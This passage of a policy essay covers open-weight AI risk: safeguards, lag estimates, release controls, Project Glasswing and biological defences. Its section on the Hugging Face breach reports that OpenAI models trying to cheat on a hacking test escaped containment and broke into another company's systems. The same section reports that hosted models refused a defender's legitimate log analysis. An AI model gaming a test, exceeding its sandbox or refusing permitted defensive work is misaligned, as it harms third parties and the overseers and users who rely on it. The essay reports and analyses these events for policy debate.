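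Nobody has measured how many people this deters, and the figure in Commey's standard example is only an assumption.

The value of a removable safeguard also depends on the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The total damage from fraud, harassment or amateur hacking depends largely on how many people attempt it, so a cheap safeguard that deters even a third of them is worthwhile. A pandemic could begin with one capable and determined group, the kind of user who would get hold of a copy with the safeguard removed. A developer should therefore train its open-weight models to refuse, but it should ignore those refusals when deciding whether a model with dangerous biological knowledge is safe to publish.

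Filtering and suppression during training are more useful against determined people, who have to find suitable material and retrain the model to undo them. But if one person succeeds and publishes the result, everyone else can download a model with the knowledge restored. How long the protection lasts depends partly on whether the people able to undo it share their work, and on how quickly hosting sites remove the copies.

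## Why the release of open weights is hard to control

Safeguards inside downloadable weights can slow someone determined to misuse a model, but researchers have not yet found one that holds indefinitely. So governments and companies have also looked for ways to control which weights developers publish, who hosts the copies, and who has the computers to run them.

### Copies, countries and competitors

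The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the release of weights as one-directional. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards.

The copies also change as they spread. Users adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, often without saying where it came from. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million models by 2025, and that users increasingly upload modified versions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks, and copies of a model would be much harder to find than physical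 equipment.

No single government has authority over all the developers. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, Mistral is French, and the American companies that have published weights include Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The US Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company, but Americans can still download Zhipu's models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

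A single release of open weights can supply everyone. Suppose ten developers could each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If five of the ten kept a promise never to publish, the chance would still be about 67%. A rule that covers only some developers may therefore do more to delay a release than to prevent it.

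Criminals already use open-weight models. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded without it.

### How the lag is measured

If someone will probably publish an equivalent model eventually, it matters how soon. Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open models by taking an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test, and counting the time between the two releases.

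How far behind open models appear depends on the test. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is a good example because several groups tested it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The US government's CAISI ran its own tests of general ability and hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking with 70 separate exercises and with attacks on simulated networks.

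| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

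These figures measure how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, not how long open-weight models will take to match the best closed model. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show when an open-weight model will reach 60.

Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability. That was an average of eight points on its index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In hacking, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

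The House committees wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity, since GLM-5.3 had matched Claude Mythos Preview after five months. The warning is fair, but the five-month lag is weak evidence that the gap is closing, because it falls within the range of four to seven months that the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July. In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held". The capabilities of open-weight models have changed more than the gap has.

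The estimates could be wrong in either direction. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. A developer can make its model look more capable than it is by training it on material that resembles a well-known test. The published estimates cover general ability and hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

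### Kimi K3

Beijing-based Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that its licence is restrictive.

Between those dates, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 using the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

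The institutes also gave Kimi K3 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. None of Kimi K3's attacks achieved the worst outcome for a victim, in which the attacker can run whatever code they like. The best models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

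Kimi K3 was therefore well behind, although the institutes had run only a few tests and called their results preliminary. The simulated network again had no active defenders. The comparison also understates how useful Kimi K3 was to criminals, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which members of the public cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses.

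The institutes published these findings four days before the weights came out. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned people, but they had no power to make a Chinese company delay the release.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, soon did much better. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that it took over a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Claude Mythos 5. On a harder version, it succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model got through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the same class as a model that Anthropic gives only to vetted users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed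 models to have open-weight equivalents in 2027.

### The cost of running a large model

Kimi K3 is far too big to run on an ordinary computer. At half a byte each, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot recommends using 64 chips or more, which leaves room for the model to work at a useful speed. In their framework, Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore expect well-resourced groups to be the main misusers of the largest open-weight models.

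But attackers can rent the chips instead of buying them, or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one attempt at the 32-step attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models of similar ability. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Epoch AI also had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

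The size of these models therefore makes it harder to use them privately, more than it makes it harder to use them at all. A state agency can run Kimi K3 in its own data centre, where nobody else will see what the agency does with it, but a small criminal group probably has to run it on another company's computers, and that company might notice what the group is doing.

This obstacle shrinks over time as developers produce compact models that match older, larger ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware became only about 30% cheaper each year, so most of the fall must have come from other improvements, such as more efficient models.

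If a new ability takes four to seven months to appear in open weights and a year to reach a home computer, the cost of hardware protects the public for roughly five to eight months after the open-weight release. This protection could last longer against hacking, because Epoch AI measured general performance and a compact model may be worse at long attacks.

### The developer's decision and tiered release

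Before publishing a model's weights, the developer can keep the model hosted while outsiders test it, publish a smaller version instead, or decide not to publish. It can also attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but criminals will ignore the licence and even governments may. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's Llama models although the licence prohibited this.

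Unless the law restricts them, developers decide whether to release weights based on their own interests. The House committees describe Chinese open-weight releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, with state support for developers that lose money. That strategy could change, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction might slow the spread of open weights more than anything the US government can do.

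Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer may publish a model's weights only if it can show that the risks are manageable. More dangerous models would require more evidence, while most open-weight models would face few or no restrictions. This is sensible because open-weight models vary widely. Among the ten text models most downloaded from Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times as large as others.

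A government can impose tiers on its own developers and on those who want to sell in its market, but it needs a way to identify the dangerous models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, three leading open-weight models of the past year, took between 4.2 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations each, roughly half the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model individually, but only after it notices the danger.

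Gomes also points out that people who modify a model take on a developer's duties under the EU rules only if the change is significant, and that removing safeguards takes too little computing to count. The gap is larger in the United States, where the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly does not cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

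Tiers based on tests of dangerous abilities would work better than tiers based on the amount of computation used in training. The tests would have to cover modified versions of the model, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, because the developer cannot move the model to a stricter tier after releasing its weights.

### Sharing sites and companies that run open models

A government could require sites such as Hugging Face to ask for safety test results before hosting a very capable model, and to take down copies with the safeguards removed. Sites cannot inspect millions of models closely, but few are capable enough to need close inspection. This rule would mainly hinder casual misusers, and it would not cover sites in other countries or people who share files directly.

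Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI run open-weight models on their own servers and charge customers to use them. These companies can filter and monitor their customers' use, as a closed developer can. A law could require them to apply the same safeguards to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro as a closed developer would have to apply to an equivalent model.

This is probably the most useful control that remains after publication, because the largest models are hard to run privately. It would mainly affect small criminal groups and individuals. States could avoid it by using their own hardware, and other attackers could use a provider in a country without such a law. Someone could also install the model on rented chips, and the company that owns the chips would know how much computing the customer used, but not necessarily what for. Providers can't stop people from running smaller models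 at home with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio.

It would also be hard to find out who is running these models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers or signed a contract with them, so a regulator would have no sales records to check.

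Gomes suggests making companies liable for some of these harms. Sites could be liable for what they host, businesses for defects in the modified models they deploy, and suppliers of computing power for failing to check whether a customer is evading export controls. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful even without inspections, but it has no effect on an anonymous volunteer who uploads a dangerous copy.

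### Chips

Chips are easier to control than weights because they can't be copied digitally and are concentrated in a few places. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, and that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with suitable chips.

The US uses export controls to try to keep the best chips out of China. The controls may delay China's next models, open or closed, but they do little to limit the use of models that are already public, because running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Chinese developers can also get around the limits on training. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Developers can also rent chips in other countries, and distillation lets them build better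 models with the chips they have. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite the restrictions.

Gomes would rather build controls into the chips. A chip could keep a verifiable record of large jobs, limit the size of jobs that nobody has approved, or stop working if someone moves it to a forbidden country. Weights could then circulate freely, but anyone using them on a large scale would need approved hardware. This would take years, since the chips already in use have no such features. Somebody would also have to oversee what people do with their computers, which Gomes acknowledges is a problem for civil liberties. Even with a reliable record of a job's size, overseers could not tell whether the model was repairing software or attacking it.

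### International agreement

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement without China would not cover them. Governments have made little progress toward an agreement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, but their declaration did not address the dangers specific to advanced models. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

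Gomes proposes an institution for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors can measure whether uranium is missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. An AI agency would have a better chance of inspecting large data centres and testing models before publication than of tracking copies afterwards.

An agreement limited to biological weapons seems the most achievable, because a pandemic would also harm the country whose developer had published the model. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, since governments hack one another. Chinese developers take part in discussions about risk. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, helped write the framework for open-weight models, but it also published GLM-5.3, so agreement on principles may not be enough to prevent the release of a particular model.

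### The case for openness

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving plans to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. At first, no company that sold access to a closed frontier model had signed. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

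The letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model that customers have built services on, as Fable 5's users discovered in June, but nobody can take away weights that a customer has downloaded. Gomes thinks this independence is especially important for poorer countries, which cannot train their own frontier models and would otherwise have to send their data to foreign companies.

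Privacy and research are further benefits. AISI's own staff, for example, use open-weight models for safety research that requires access to the weights.

The signatories also argue that restrictions would weaken defenders, who need models as good as the attackers' to find flaws and respond to intrusions. In July, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights, but it does not show that they benefit more than attackers.

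The letter is right that closed models can fail too. Hackers can break into a closed developer, and if everyone relies on a few such companies, one failure can affect everyone. Nvidia similarly says in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". However, the letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are published. A closed developer can respond to misuse it discovers, which is the main advantage that the comparison with closed models leaves out.

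Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open-weight models, and cloud providers rent out computers to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. David Sacks and other critics suspected them of seeking rules that would keep out competitors.

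### The case for restriction

The main argument for restricting the release of weights is that publication is permanent. Delaying a model that turns out to be safe deprives people of some months of benefits, but nobody can correct the mistake of publishing one that turns out to be dangerous. The argument is strongest when no equivalent model is available and the worst outcome is a catastrophe, and much weaker when attackers can already download something just as good.

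In a statement from late July, Amodei says that Anthropic does not want to ban open-weight models as a category, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, whether or not it publishes them.

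Anthropic instead supports tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei disputes the letter's view that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants models tested before release to settle such questions. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

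That is a stronger reason for restriction than any in the dispute over hacking, because defenders can at least patch their software and open-weight models already match Mythos 5 on AISI's tests. Still, mandatory testing would in effect ban publishing any model that failed, even though Anthropic opposes a ban on all open-weight models. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to work. Until China takes part, the tests would mostly restrain developers elsewhere.

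In the House committees' report of November 20, the Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar worry most about American companies becoming dependent on Chinese models. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing those models systematically, and having companies keep an inventory of the AI in their products (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

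These measures could protect American organisations from hidden defects in the models they use. They would not stop an attacker from downloading the same models, which was Amodei's objection to a ban. The chairmen also want the United States to build its own open-weight models. This would increase the number of capable models that anyone can download, but Congress could require American developers to test the new ones before release.

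## Giving defenders the advantage

No control on open weights can guarantee that attackers will never get a dangerous capability. Developers and governments can also use the time before attackers get one to protect likely targets. This protection works against any model, including one that nobody can filter or withdraw.

### Differential development and defensive acceleration

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general argument for "differential technological development". This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible and profitable technology, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories, but could influence how fast technologies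 arrive and in what order.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The name is a response to "effective accelerationism", a movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin thought that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but that AI is different enough to deserve unusual care. CryptoSlate quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

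The two proposals overlap, but Buterin is more concerned with who ends up with power. Bostrom's proposal includes slowing dangerous technologies, which usually requires a government or company to decide what is dangerous. Buterin puts more weight on building protection, preferably protection that people can use without depending on a central authority. Project Glasswing, which gave chosen defenders a head start, is closer to Bostrom's idea. An open-weight model that any hospital can use to check its own software is closer to Buterin's, though attackers can download it too.

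Neither proposal is easy to apply to a model that finds software flaws, because attackers and defenders can both use it. Whether it protects anyone depends on who uses it first and what they manage to do with the results.

### What Project Glasswing found

A software flaw remains dangerous until several people have done their work. Someone has to find the flaw, and someone has to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. A programmer who knows the software then has to write and test a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

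AI has sped up the first of these steps far more than the others. On May 22, 2026, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software within a month, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity.

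Some partners also fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But partners repair most of their own products privately, so outsiders can't count how many of the 10,000 flaws remain.

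There are better records for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
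| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2% of everything the models had flagged. Some of the reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without the outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them. The patched total also doesn't account for users who may not have installed the new versions.

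### Where the repairs stalled

Checking causes the first delay, because an outside firm has to reproduce each flaw and write a report that a maintainer can use. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace. The company has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

The second delay comes from the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high-severity or critical flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

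The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many projects written in the programming language JavaScript, stopped all security work from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most JavaScript security work and that the break was meant to help them keep going. The foundation still published 34 security flaws in September, its highest monthly total so far.

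Critics think Anthropic has made the maintainers' problem worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's public list of findings in early September and early November. In that time, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, but the number marked "fixed" rose by only 15, from 202 to 217.

That comparison understates how many flaws have been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the 217 are only the findings listed as "fixed", while the dashboard counts 629 for which maintainers have released a patch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's figure in early September as 421, so maintainers had patched about 208 more in the two months. That is many more than 15, but still very few compared with nearly 12,000 new findings. VulnCheck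 also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells data about software flaws.

The critics have stronger evidence about the quality of the reports. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but that figure covers only 17% of all findings and includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that maintainers see no need to fix. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws.

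The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious for another reason. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a comment on the May update, he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has to keep the details of an unpatched flaw secret, so part of this complaint has no good remedy. But it does publish a digital fingerprint for the findings it has reported or plans to report, which reveals nothing now but will let outsiders check later that the company has not altered the record.

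More careful reporting seems to lead to more repairs. KIberblick, which runs a small AI scanning service, reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects after checking each one, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Both efforts are much smaller than Anthropic's, and checking 38,000 findings to that standard would take far longer.

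Patching is also easier when the organisation that finds a flaw owns the code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, without having to persuade a volunteer to read a report. The slow pace of patching in open source is therefore due as much to how the work is organised as to the difficulty of writing patches.

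Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patches installed. In October it launched a free scanning service that open-source projects can choose to join (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects that join have at least agreed to receive the reports, but their maintainers may still have to sort real flaws from false alarms.

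### How a backlog can help attackers

Finding a flaw does not by itself make anyone less safe, because the flaw exists whether or not a defender finds it. But a growing backlog of known, unpatched flaws can help attackers in several ways.

The records may leak, and anyone who stole a list of thousands of confirmed flaws would not have to search for them. Each security firm or maintainer who receives a report adds another place it could be stolen from.

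Patches also help attackers. Epoch AI's work on Firefox showed that attackers can work backwards from a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can then target people who have not updated. When developers release patches faster, they therefore protect users who update promptly, but can leave others worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

A flood of reports also uses up maintainers' attention. If most reports are marked urgent, a maintainer may spend a week on minor bugs while a serious one goes unfixed, and someone else may find it in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. The other finders helped to fix those flaws, but an attacker could have found them just as easily.

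There is little sign so far that criminals are exploiting the flaws Anthropic finds. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to the company. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the flaws were never very useful to attackers, but they may instead have been useful and patched in time. The count also leaves out the thousands of findings that are still secret.

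In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Organisations can use some of that time to set up multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and good records of network activity, which make an intrusion harder even if the attacker knows a flaw that nobody has fixed.

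### What happens when both sides invest more

AI lets attackers and defenders search for flaws much more intensively than before. In their 2019 paper *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked which side gains when both invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender once investment is high enough. They called this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

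A small example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in with any flaw that the defender has not fixed. If the defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds, and the two sides search independently, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is:

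1 − (1 − p(1 − fp))¹⁰

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker's chance if the defender fixes everything it finds | Attacker's chance if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 94.4% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 99.9% |

When neither side searches much, the attacker rarely finds anything. When both search moderately, the attacker almost always finds something the defender missed. When both search very thoroughly, the defender finds nearly everything, and the program is about as safe as when neither searched much. But in the last column, where the defender can fix only half of what it finds, better searching by both sides never makes the program safer.

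The numbers are invented, and the example is greatly simplified. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders who patch quickly. Developers also keep introducing flaws as they write new code, but they can scan that code before releasing it, when flaws are easy to fix and no user has to install anything. Anthropic expects this to make software much more secure in the long run, but regards the period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly as dangerous. That period could last as long as repair lags behind discovery, on Garfinkel and Dafoe's account.

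### Biological defences

Defenders cannot patch the human body as they would software, so they have to rely on several partial protections. Most of these work the same way whether an attacker used a hosted model, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

The earliest protection is to make materials harder to get. Many companies that make custom DNA compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to do this to a common standard. An attacker with perfect instructions still needs the DNA, so a supplier's refusal can stop someone whom no AI developer could have stopped.

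An attacker may find a supplier that does not screen, and screening software may not recognise an unfamiliar sequence. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some screening software missed. The team worked only on computers and told the suppliers before publishing. Updated software then caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. This is one of the few cases in biology that resembles a software patch, because the defence was a program that suppliers could update.

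If an attacker releases a pathogen, early detection limits how far it spreads before anyone responds. Laboratories can look for viruses in sewage, which contains traces even from infected people who have not seen a doctor. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered young children an extra vaccine dose before doctors had diagnosed any cases of paralysis. Outbreaks grow exponentially, so if infections double every four days, officials who notice an outbreak 20 days sooner face one thirty-second as many cases.

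Protective equipment can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen. A well-fitted respirator filters particles out of the air whatever virus they carry, and better ventilation and air filters also help regardless of the virus. Governments can buy all of these years ahead, but people have to be willing to wear respirators, and stockpiles have to be large enough. Hospitals in many countries ran short of respirators in 2020.

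Vaccines can give much better protection, but they arrive late. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, so an AI model that designs vaccines faster would have saved very little time.

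Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In 100 days, an outbreak that doubles every four days would double 25 times if nothing slowed it, so one case could become more than 30 million. Other measures have to slow the outbreak until the vaccine is ready.

Early access to an AI model helps defenders less in biology than in computer security. A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of machines almost for free, whereas a health service delivering a vaccine needs factories, refrigerators, trained staff and people willing to be vaccinated. Most of the useful work in biology has to happen before anyone knows what the threat is, and much of it depends on public spending on equipment and surveillance. But equipment and surveillance remain useful after a developer publishes a model's weights.

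### The Hugging Face breach

Filters that developers built to stop attackers can also block defenders who use AI. The best-known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

An AI agent system broke into Hugging Face and operated from July 9 to July 13 without a person directing it. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords and access keys, but the company found no sign that it had altered any public model.

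Hugging Face then needed to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first sent this material to Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face later reported that the models "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave its systems.

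The incident quickly became an argument against safeguards. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), David Sacks calls the incident proof that safeguards had impaired defence, and sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who obviously don't respect any guardrails.

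Both men spoke before anyone knew who the attacker was. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block such work.

So the breach, which did not involve a criminal with an unrestricted open-weight model, happened partly because a developer had removed its safeguards for a test without containing the models securely enough. This makes it a poor argument for removing safeguards more widely.

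The complaint about over-blocking is still fair. Hugging Face was a legitimate defender doing urgent work, and the filters could not tell it apart from an attacker. The filters hindered the investigation, but neither company has reported that the refusals let the intruder do more damage. Hugging Face wrote that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

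Trusted access is another remedy, but only if defenders apply in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its cyber programme after the breach. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications within two days, but even that would be slow during an intrusion that lasted five days. Small organisations are the least likely to have either a verified account or the hardware for a large open-weight model, so they may have the most trouble getting help from AI in an emergency.

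Sacks's argument also supports unblocking only those abilities that open-weight models already have. If GLM-5.2 can read attack logs, a filter that stops Fable from reading them mostly inconveniences defenders.

### Warning people about weak cryptography

No single company could repair the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5, 2026. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some of the methods that protect the internet, so everyone who uses those methods has to replace them.

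Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the discoveries first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. According to their joint statement, published by Anthropic, a government announcement on December 2 referred to the discoveries. The National Security Agency used that announcement to urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for them. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

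They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had publicly described two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. One was a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other was a new way to attack a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most common method for encrypting data. Anthropic disclosed them because neither affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could learn from them without putting anyone at risk.

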